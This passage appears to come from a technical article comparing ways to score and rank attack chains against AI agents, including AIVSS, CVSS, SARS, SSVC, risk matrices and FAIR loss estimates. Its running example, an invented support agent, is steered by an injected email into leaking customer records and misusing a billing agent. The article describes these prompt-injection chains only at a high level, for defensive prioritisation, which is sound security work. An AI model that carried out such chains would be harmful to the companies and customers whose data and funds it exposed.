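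In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker injects instructions into a public-facing agent that can generate code, and the agent infects internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. The agent gets 0.5 for persistence and self-modification and 1 for everything else, which makes a factor sum of 9:

AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1 = 9.9.

### When protection breaks through the floor

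OWASP's mitigation factor applies to the sum of the CVSS score and the amount added for the agent's capabilities, so the final score can fall below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a "floor". In the tool-misuse case, the CVSS score is 9.4. Partial mitigation lowers the final score from 9.9 to 8.2, and strong mitigation lowers it to 6.6.

Lowering the score for good protection is reasonable, since CVSS also allows adjustments for a company's environment. But the fixed factors oddly cap the score at 8.3 for any flaw with partial mitigation, which rules out a Critical rating, and at 6.7 for any flaw with strong mitigation, which rules out High as well. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work.

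The effect of a control also depends on where the assessor enters it. If the assessor enters human approval of every action in the tool-misuse case as a drop in autonomy from 1 to 0, the factor sum falls from 9 to 8, but the score still rounds to 9.9. If the assessor enters it as strong mitigation instead, the score is 6.6. An assessor could also do both, which would count the same approval twice.

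### Why different flaws end up with similar scores

A flaw with a CVSS score of only 5.0 in the same agent would get

5.0 + (10 − 5.0) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.4.

The two flaws are 4.4 points apart in CVSS but only about half a point apart in AIVSS, and both are Critical. With these factors, each CVSS point adds 0.127 to the final score, and every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical. The formula would give a score of 8.7 even to a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which does no harm.

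This comparison assumes that both flaws have the same factor sum. OWASP tells assessors to rate the factors separately for each flaw, and its examples sometimes rate a capability as 0 because the attack doesn't involve it, so the less serious flaw might get a lower sum. But the scoring guide defines the factors as properties of the agent, so two careful assessors could reach different sums for the same flaw.

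AIVSS scores also bunch together in OWASP's own ten examples. They run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High, while the CVSS scores for the same examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. All ten examples assume weak or absent mitigation, so scores from real assessments may be more spread out.

OWASP also says that AIVSS can significantly change the order in which CVSS ranks flaws, but only one pair changes places among the ten examples. Impersonation with a faked identity scores 7.4 under CVSS and 9.3 under AIVSS, while a failure that cascades through several agents scores 7.1 and 9.4. Both AIVSS scores fall in the Critical band, and OWASP advises treating differences within that band as unimportant.

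A high score can still help in deciding what to fix. In OWASP's lowest-scoring example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, and AIVSS raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the company should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focus on the flaw. This advice makes sense if the flaw is susceptibility to prompt injection, which may be impossible to remove completely, but less sense for an ordinary software bug, since a proper patch leaves nothing for the agent to make worse.

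### Reach and record counts in AIVSS

Suppose the email attack on the invented company's support agent has a CVSS score of 7.0. The agent might get 1 for autonomy, language, non-determinism and persistence, 0.5 for tools, context, opacity and multi-agent work, and 0 for the other two factors. The factors then sum to 6, and the AIVSS score is 8.7.

Moving half the customer data, by weight, into an archive cut expected reach by 28 per cent. The move changes none of the ten factors, and the CVSS confidentiality rating would probably stay high, so the AIVSS score would still be 8.7. Limiting each lookup to the customer who sent the email might lower that rating. AIVSS can therefore distinguish 200,000 records from one, but it can make few distinctions in between.

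Isolating the billing agent from the memory store and the tickets cut expected reach by 39 per cent. The support agent would then work alone, which lowers the multi-agent factor to 0, but the AIVSS score would fall only to 8.6. The score would fall further if the assessor also lowered the CVSS ratings for harm to other systems.

The same reach can affect the score twice. OWASP tells assessors to base those CVSS ratings on everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegation and messages to other agents. Assessors then rate tools and multi-agent work again among the ten factors.

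In the cascading failures example, the CVSS score of 7.1 already includes serious harm to agents further along the chain. The assessor then adds 1 for multi-agent work and 0.5 for tools. Setting both to 0 would lower the final score from 9.4 to 8.9 and the flaw's rating from Critical to High. The assessor uses the same connections as evidence for both the CVSS score and these factors, even though OWASP might argue that the factors measure how an agent spreads harm and CVSS measures the harm itself.

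### Why averaging the scores is a mistake

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores. The scale is ordinal, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and an average has no clear meaning. OWASP also advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, because both are Critical, but acting on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because they fall in different severity bands.

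The same objection applies to the formula. It adds to the CVSS score a percentage of the difference between that score and 10, which makes sense only if CVSS points are equal in size. FIRST's account of how it built CVSS 4.0 gives little reason to think they are.

The ratings in CVSS 4.0 can combine in about 15 million ways. FIRST sorted these into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It ranked the groups from their answers using the Elo method, which ranks chess players by the results of their games. Five members of its working group then marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. It then fitted the ranked groups into the scores available in each band. The scores reflect expert opinion about which groups are more severe, so a score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 4.

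AIVSS uses the same severity cutoffs as CVSS, although OWASP says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores. Nobody has shown that 9.0 is the right cutoff for rating an agent's risk Critical.

### Scores for a whole path

A different approach scores the path through an attack graph instead of a single flaw. In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) proposes a "chain severity" score for AI agents that carry out authorised security tests. The score is separate from CVSS and reflects where a flaw leads and how risky each step is. In a simulated company network, it raised three flaws from Medium to Critical because they lay on a path to full control.

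Raising such flaws is sensible, but a path score can easily reward length. Suppose the invented company's team takes the first flaw's own score, adds 2.0 if the path reaches a critical asset, and adds 0.5 for each step:

path score = flaw score + 2.0 + 0.5 × number of steps.

If the weakness in the support agent scores 5.0, the three-step route to the ledger through the memory store gets 5.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 8.5. If a ticket contains a pasted payment token, the attacker needs only two steps, reading the ticket and using the token, so this route gets 8.0.

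The longer route ranks higher, although it is much less likely to work. It succeeds 16 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). If reading the ticket and using the token each succeed nine times in ten, the shorter route works 81 per cent of the time.

Capping the score at 10 would not solve this. If the weakness scored 8.0 instead of 5.0, the two routes would score 11.5 and 11.0 without a cap, and both would score 10 with one. The team would no longer rank the harder route first, but it couldn't tell the routes apart by score.

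Adding points for each step makes sense for showing how many components the attacker compromises, but not for deciding which chain to fix first, because each extra step is another chance for the attack to fail.

### A blast-radius rating for skills

Some scores include the blast radius explicitly. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) rate the skills that agents load. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score, or SARS, combines five ratings from 0 to 3:

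SARS = (2I + 1.5D + 1.5R + 2B + 2C) ÷ 2.7.

I is how easily outside text can redirect the skill, D is how sensitive its data is, R is how irreversible its actions are, B is its blast radius, and C is how much more dangerous it becomes alongside other skills. Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers chose the weights themselves instead of fitting them to data.

The blast-radius rating depends on who could be harmed:

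- 0 means only the user who made the request.
- 1 means a limited group, such as a team.
- 2 means all users of a service.
- 3 means outside systems or other organisations.

This is clearer than the CVSS ratings for other systems but still easy to misapply. The paper's worked example is a skill that deletes email from the user's mailbox. Hossain and colleagues give it a blast radius of 1 because the harm stays within that mailbox, although the rating should be 0 under their own definition. Correcting it lowers SARS from 7.2 to 6.5, which moves the skill from High to Medium.

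A language model assigns the ratings after reading the skill's files, without running anything. It also chooses the CVSS ratings, from which ordinary code calculates the CVSS score. By 24 May 2026 the project's public leaderboard contained 1,299 evaluations, most by Qwen2.5-14B. Of these, 164 were High or Critical under CVSS, compared with 48 under SARS.

The clearest mismatch between CVSS and blast radius is for windows-control, a skill that can operate a Windows desktop. It has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 but a blast radius of only 1. Its CVSS ratings include serious harm to other systems, which is hard to reconcile with a blast radius of 1. The ratings also list the skill as already exploited by attackers, although the model had only read its files. At least part of the mismatch may therefore come from the model's mistakes. Part of it could also arise because CVSS measures how bad the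 damage is, while blast radius measures how far it spreads.

Blast radius and CVSS rank categories of malicious skill in nearly the same order. Hossain and colleagues give average ratings for seven categories in a separate set of 100 labelled skills, and the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. Memory poisoning comes first on both. These averages don't support a general claim that blast radius and CVSS diverge, though they can hide disagreements about individual skills and they treat the steps from 0 to 3 as equal.

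SARS as a whole diverges from CVSS in some categories. Skills that expose data average 1.84 in CVSS and those with supply-chain problems average 2.30, but the average ratings for each category give a SARS of about 5.1. The difference comes mainly from how easily text can redirect these skills and how well they combine with others. Their average blast radius is 1.00, the lowest of any malicious category.

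The choice of model matters more than any of these differences. Four models tested on 100 labelled skills, 78 malicious and 22 harmless, had detection rates from 35 to 95 per cent. The average SARS was 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B and 5.06 with Qwen2.5-32B. Hossain and colleagues report that their system caught all 78 malicious skills with no false alarms, but they also report a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three. A team that uses SARS should compare only scores from the same model, and have a person check the ratings behind any score that affects a decision.

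### How much scoring systems disagree

Established scoring systems for ordinary software disagree too. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared several on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. They included two older versions of CVSS and three other systems:

- EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.
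- IronMiner, a commercial system from Lockheed Martin, rates the threat from 1 to 10 using reports of attacks and available attack code.
- SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend one of four levels of urgency.

The study covered 659 records of flaws in 27 software products, and 113 of these records had scores from both CVSS 2 and CVSS 3. The two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 at most. A team could therefore change a flaw's apparent severity just by switching to the newer version.

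CVSS 3 and IronMiner had the same average score of 7.55, but they ranked the flaws differently. IronMiner's ranking agreed much better with that of EPSS extended to a full year (rank correlation 0.77). IronMiner and EPSS both measure how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, while CVSS mainly measures how severe it is. SSVC agreed only weakly with the others, partly because it put 621 of the 659 records in its least urgent category.

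Hellsten and colleagues conclude that the systems measure different things, and that disagreement between them doesn't show any of them is wrong. Three of the six researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which sells IronMiner, but they don't claim that it is the best. The study covers neither AI agents nor CVSS 4.0, so it can't show how much AIVSS or SARS would disagree with other systems.

It also describes earlier research that found similar problems. Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 flaws with four systems, and only five flaws made the top 100 in all four. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so the systems agreed a little. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 professional users of CVSS and found that people disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings. A difference of a few tenths of a point may therefore reflect only who scored the flaw or when they scored it.

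Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the systems into one number, either by adding or by multiplying:

risk score = w₁ × CVSS + w₂ × EPSS + w₃ × SSVC

priority score = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS).

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1, and SSVC's four levels of urgency become 2, 5, 8 and 10. The researchers call both formulas heuristics and leave testing them to later work.

Both scores have problems with scale. CVSS runs from 0 to 10 but EPSS only from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, going from no chance of exploitation to certainty adds just 0.33 to the risk score. Rescaling EPSS would fix this. The priority score depends most on how SSVC is converted into numbers. A flaw with a CVSS score of 10 that attackers are certain to exploit gets 4.0 if SSVC puts it in the least urgent category, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 and no predicted exploitation gets 5.0 if SSVC puts it in the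 most urgent. A company may want this ranking, but it results from the choice of 2 and 10, and Hellsten and colleagues give no data to support those values.

### Which dimensions each score captures

EPSS and IronMiner estimate whether attackers will exploit a flaw, which is not one of the six dimensions of a chain's blast radius. The other scores cover some of those dimensions, mostly in a few broad levels. The last column shows the invented company's additive path score.

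| Dimension | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.8 | SARS | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Harm to other systems, but not their number | Breadth of tools, in three levels | Who could be harmed, in four levels | Only whether the path reaches a critical asset |
| Privilege level | Indirectly, through the type of harm | Power of tools, combined with their breadth | Only whether actions are reversible | Only through the flaw's own score |
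| Data exposed | None, low or high | Only through CVSS | Sensitivity, but not quantity | Only through the flaw's own score |
| Lateral movement | All other systems together | Other systems through CVSS, plus the multi-agent factor | Danger in combination with other skills | Number of steps, but not their probability |
| Likelihood of detection | No | Only how traceable the agent is | No | No |
| Effectiveness of containment | Only through adjustments for the company's environment | Mitigation factor, in three levels | No | No |

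## Ranking chains without a single score

A theft of customer records and a false payment can get the same AIVSS score, even though preventing them requires different controls. A security team can keep such differences visible by comparing whole profiles, looking up an action in a table, or estimating losses in money.

### Comparing profiles

A chain's profile is its values on all six dimensions. One chain outranks, or dominates, another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. A higher value is worse for access, privilege, exposed data and lateral movement, and a lower value is worse for detection and containment.

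This comparison needs no weights or common unit, because the team compares records only with records and probabilities only with probabilities. But it needs a value on every dimension for both chains. The Drift and Hugging Face profiles have too many unknown values for a full comparison, even if all the known values had ranked the same chain as worse.

Suppose the invented company limits its support agent to looking up the sender's own record. The email attack then exposes less data and is no worse on any other dimension, so the original chain dominates the restricted one. This ranking doesn't require deciding what a record is worth. But dominance can't rank a theft of 3,000 records against a false payment, because the theft exposes more data, while the payment requires more lateral movement and changes the ledger.

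Undecided pairs become more common with every dimension the team adds. If the six dimensions were unrelated and no values tied, one chain would dominate the other in only about 3 per cent of pairs. Among 100 such chains, about 59 would have no other chain ranked above them, compared with about five if there were only two dimensions. In practice, the dimensions are probably related, since broad privileges tend to expose more data, so the method should decide somewhat more pairs.

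Estimating values as ranges leaves even more pairs of chains unranked. A team can be sure that one chain dominates another only if, on every dimension, the first chain's mildest plausible value is at least as bad as the second's worst. If staff have a 20 to 28 per cent chance of noticing one chain in time and a 25 to 40 per cent chance of noticing the other, the ranges overlap, so the team cannot be sure which chain is harder to detect in time.

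### Looking up an action

With SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and looks up what to do. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The method was long known as a decision tree. *Use "Decision Table" Instead of "Decision Tree"*, from CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to security flaws, explains that the name changed in 2025 because "decision tree" means something else in machine learning.

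Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, argue that numbers are most useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, and that managing software flaws meets neither condition. They also point out that CVSS scores are meant to be accurate only to within half a point. They estimate that a flaw scored 8.9 has about a 40 per cent chance of belonging in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

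CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives the table for a company deciding how urgently to install a patch:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No evidence; public demonstration or well-known method; active attacks |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How bad is the harm to people and to the organisation's mission? | Low; medium; high; very high |

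Each of the 72 combinations of answers leads to one of four actions. Defer means doing nothing for now, and Scheduled means waiting for regular maintenance. Out-of-cycle means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. Immediate means putting all resources into the fix, even if normal operations have to pause.

Anyone can email the invented company's support agent, so its exposure is open. Prompt injection is a well-known method, and attackers can automate it. The action is Scheduled if the harm is medium and Out-of-cycle if it is high. Once there is reliable evidence of active attacks, the action becomes Out-of-cycle for medium harm and Immediate for high harm.

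CERT/CC considers chains when it rates a system's exposure. It rates exposure as controlled if an attacker can exploit a flaw only by chaining it with others, and as small if the chain is too long to execute reliably. Longer chains therefore tend to get less urgent actions, which is more sensible than adding points for each step. For example, an attacker can reach the billing agent only through another component, so its exposure is controlled. When harm is high, this lowers the action from Out-of-cycle to Scheduled.

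Exposure can also count as controlled if a mitigation reliably interrupts the attack, which requires detection to be reliable and fast enough. The company has a 28 per cent chance of noticing the attack before data leaves, so its exposure would not count as controlled on this basis.

Under SSVC's own dominance rule, set out in CERT/CC's *Decision Points are Ordered Sets*, a case at least as high as another on every question must never get a less urgent action. All 72 rows follow this rule. Where neither case dominates, people have to choose the actions, which CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* treats as a matter of risk appetite. Two teams may assign different actions to the same answers, as long as each documents its choice and applies it consistently.

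The disadvantage is a coarse ranking. Of the 72 combinations, 42 lead to Scheduled and only three to Immediate, so a team with fifty chains marked Scheduled still has to decide where to start. Adding questions would make the table too large. CERT/CC suggests reconsidering a table once it has more than about 15 combinations per action, and its own patching table has 18. A table with three levels for each of the six dimensions would have 729 rows. A team could instead choose three questions, such as whether the harm is reversible, how likely the chain is to succeed, and how likely staff are to notice in time. With three levels each, the table would have 27 rows.

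### Why multiplying ratings can reverse the order

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with ratings for likelihood along one side and ratings for harm along the other. They often multiply or add the two ratings to rank risks. Three invented chains show what can go wrong:

| Chain | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
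| B | 0.02 | $4 million | $80,000 |
| C | 0.10 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The chains rank B, A, C by expected loss; B, C, A by loss if the chain happens; and A, C, B by probability. No chain dominates another on both probability and loss, because in every pair the more likely chain causes the smaller loss.

Suppose a team rates probabilities below 0.05 as 1, those from 0.05 to 0.25 as 2 and higher ones as 3. It rates losses below $300,000 as 1, those up to $1 million as 2 and larger ones as 3. Multiplying the ratings gives A and B a score of 3 and C a score of 4, so C ranks first even though it has the smallest expected loss. Adding them gives all three chains a score of 4. If the team labels the top level 5 instead of 3, which keeps the levels in the same order, multiplying gives A and B a score of 5 and C a score of 4, so C ranks last.

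The ratings are ordinal, so both sets of labels are equally valid. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores for the same reason.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of these grids. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10 per cent. It can also give very different risks the same rating. In the example, a chain with a yearly probability of 0.04 and a loss of $50 million would get the same ratings as B, although its expected loss is 25 times as high. Cox also found that when more frequent risks tend to be less severe, as with A, B and C, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

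Rough categories are quick to apply, which helps when a team has hundreds of chains and little data. Their supporters also say that different people can apply them consistently. Speed doesn't justify multiplying the categories, because a decision table uses the same kind of categories without arithmetic. SSVC therefore avoids the relabelling problem but still loses detail.

### How far assessors agree

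Experiments can test whether people apply categories consistently. Spring and colleagues had six analysts assess nine flaws, each from the point of view of both a software supplier and a company installing the patch. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question or result | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 |
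| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure | 0.48 |
| Value of the supplier's product portfolio | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Action for the company installing the patch | 0.30 |
| Action for the supplier | 0.23 |

The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, because the fact sheets gave evidence for it, but they barely agreed on how much harm it would do. They also disagreed about what the company installing the patch should do. Their answers differed by up to two steps out of a possible three, for example Scheduled versus Immediate.

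Agreement in ordinary use might be lower still, because five of the six analysts also wrote the study, all six worked from the same fact sheets, and the researchers calculated kappa after a meeting to discuss disagreements. But it might also be higher, because kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, questions with more possible answers tend to score lower, and the researchers improved the definitions afterwards. Hellsten and colleagues describe the second version of SSVC as much more reproducible than the first but report no test of agreement.

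The reply to Cox is only partly right. Assessors can consistently apply categories that depend on observable facts, such as whether an agent can issue payments, but a rating such as "high harm" needs a concrete definition, for example more than 1,000 records or any payment that has left the bank.

### Estimating the loss in money

FAIR, which Jack Jones developed and the Open Group publishes as a standard, divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. An analyst estimates how many attempts attackers will make each year and what share of them will cause a loss, then multiplies the two to get the yearly frequency of losses. If attackers try chain B once every two years and 4 per cent of attempts cause a loss, the frequency is 0.02 losses a year.

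The loss includes direct costs, such as incident response and lost work, and possible later costs, such as fines and lost customers. The number of exposed records can help estimate the loss, but a flat price per record would be misleading. The estimate should also account for detection and containment, because they reduce either the share of attempts that succeed or the size of the loss.

Every probability has to cover the same period. Hellsten and colleagues convert the 30-day estimates from EPSS to yearly ones with

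yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30),

which turns 2 per cent into about 22 per cent if the risk stays constant. Such forecasts are not a complete basis for a loss estimate. Hellsten and colleagues cite earlier work by Koscinski and colleagues, which found that only 19.9 per cent of flaws that attackers later exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5. A low score can still be a reasonable forecast for a flaw that attackers go on to exploit, but it doesn't mean that the flaw is safe to ignore.

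The inputs are uncertain, so the analyst enters ranges. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the losses for A, B and C are known but the probabilities are not:

| Chain | Range of yearly probability | Range of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 to 0.45 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| B | 0.005 to 0.035 | $20,000 to $140,000 |
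| C | 0.05 to 0.15 | $25,000 to $75,000 |

The midpoints still give the order B, A, C, but the ranges overlap, so any of the three could have the largest expected loss. If every value within a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, B ranks first in 62 per cent of simulations, A in 26 per cent and C in 11 per cent. The full order B, A, C appears in only 40 per cent.

The draws might not be independent. If all three chains start with the same weakness in the support agent, an error in estimating that weakness affects them all. If the three probabilities always fall at the same point in their ranges, B ranks first in 83 per cent of simulations, A in 17 per cent and C in none.

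A team should publish these shares with the ranges and the assumption about dependence. B's 62 per cent depends on ranges that the team chose, so it is not a measured probability that B is the worst chain. The team should also report the typical gap in expected loss, because a difference of $1,000 is little reason to prioritise the chain that ranks first.

Simulation helps with financial decisions only if its result is in money. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact for AI failures, adjusts the result for factors such as governance and exposure, and then runs simulations to produce a composite score. The simulations can show how uncertain the score is, but a company can't compare the score with the price of a control or an insurance policy.

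### Deriving risk from an agent's failure path

With FAIR, the analyst still has to estimate how much the controls help. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (July 2026), Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues try to calculate this from the way an agent fails. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

They describe each chain as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators (the parts that carry out actions), environment and timing. At each layer on the path, something is corrupted, delayed, omitted or replayed, or an attacker abuses a connection between components. The risk of the path is

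risk = F × R × E × S × A ÷ K,

where F is the frequency of the threat, R is how reachable the system is, E is how exploitable it is, S is the severity of the final outcome and A is how much the harm spreads along the way. K is the effectiveness of the controls:

K = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability with them.

Both probabilities come from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. The controls change how quickly those moves happen. Controls that aren't on the attack's path don't affect K, so isolating the memory store wouldn't change K for an attack through tickets. If harm means the probability of catastrophe, K is another way of expressing containment effectiveness, which equals 1 − 1/K.

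Karim and colleagues add a separate penalty for time that the system spends in a degraded state without anyone being able to observe it. They apply the model to a warehouse robot that moves unsafely because of corrupted sensor data, and to a bank's agent that processes a corrupted loan document:

| Result | Warehouse robot | Bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with the controls | 51% | 22% |
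| K | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Containment effectiveness | 35% | 25% |
| Residual-risk score | 2.56 million | 0.97 million |

Both cases cover 0.75 seconds. That makes sense for a robot that has to stop before a collision, but a person reviewing a loan can't act in that time. The invented company's support agent makes a call every three seconds, so the window would cover a quarter of the interval between calls. Karim and colleagues describe the bank's window as a short operational slice. They acknowledge that the penalty for unobserved time is negligible over so short a period, but report that it becomes the largest term in a simulated 12-hour hospital shift.

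The scores have no unit, and their inputs are not calibrated to real losses. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, almost exactly the ratio between the two cases in the severity and spread values that the researchers assigned. The more detailed Markov model therefore contributes almost nothing to the difference.

The researchers validated the scores only by simulation. They ran 5,000 simulated failures for each case, and the average scores came within about 1 per cent of the direct calculations. This suggests that the calculations are correct, but the simulations use the same model and assumed values, so they can't show that real agents fail at these rates. The paper also proves that every valid path gets a well-defined score, but that score may still be inaccurate. The definition of K is useful now, because a team can estimate both of its probabilities in tests with and without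 the controls, but teams shouldn't use the risk scores until the inputs have been measured.

### Which method suits which decision

To decide what to fix first, a team can start with dominance and a decision table, which are quick and need little data. If several fixes compete for the same budget, the team should compare the expected loss each one removes with its cost. Suppose halving the probability of B costs $100,000 a year and saves $40,000 a year on average, while halving that of A costs $10,000 and saves $30,000. A should come first, despite B's larger expected loss, unless a loss of $4 million would bankrupt the company.

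To decide whether to deploy an agent, it is better to set a limit for each dimension before testing. The invented company might require that no chain can issue a payment without a person's approval, and that no more than 100 records can leave before staff stop the agent. An agent that breaks either limit isn't ready, however well it does on the other dimensions. A decision table can then specify whether to deploy the agent, reduce its permissions or hold it back. Such tables can also guide decisions other than patching. For example, CERT/CC has proposed one for deciding which software the US government should designate as critical.

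A company needs an estimate in money to decide how much insurance to buy, and the average loss is not enough. If A, B and C are independent and each happens at most once a year, the average yearly loss is $190,000. But the company would lose nothing in 62 per cent of years, more than $500,000 in about 5 per cent and at least $4 million in 2 per cent. A policy that pays at most $1 million would leave at least $3 million uncovered if B happened. Given the range for B's probability, a loss of at least $4 million could happen as rarely as once in 200 years or as often as once in 29, and the company should see both figures before choosing a policy.

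### A minimum report

All three methods need the same information about each chain. For the email attack on the invented company, a minimum report could look like this:

| Item | Value | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Support agent, steered by an outside email | One email per attempt |
| Assumptions | Independent routes and alerts; 1,000 records read and 100 emailed per minute | Ranges below show the effect of dependence |
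| Access gained | 5 resources | 3 directly, 2 by steering the billing agent |
| Privilege level | Read the customer database; write to the ledger through the billing agent | 16–30% chance of reaching the ledger |
| Data exposed | 3,000 records sent out in 30 minutes | 1,000 if stopped after 10 minutes; 200,000 reachable |
| Lateral movement | 2.6 further components expected | 2.4–2.7 |
| Likelihood of detection | 28% before data leaves; 52% by the refund | 20–28%; 30–52% |
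| Effectiveness of containment | 28% of expected reach removed by archiving half the customer data by weight | 27–33% |
| Test conditions | Model version, permissions, date and number of runs | Staff not warned; testers free to change route |

These ranges cover only dependence and response time, so the report also needs to include sampling uncertainty. If the team doesn't know a value, it should write "unknown", because a reader could mistake a blank for zero.

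The test conditions show which values need updating after a change. For example, a new model can alter the chances of lateral movement and detection without changing the agent's permissions.
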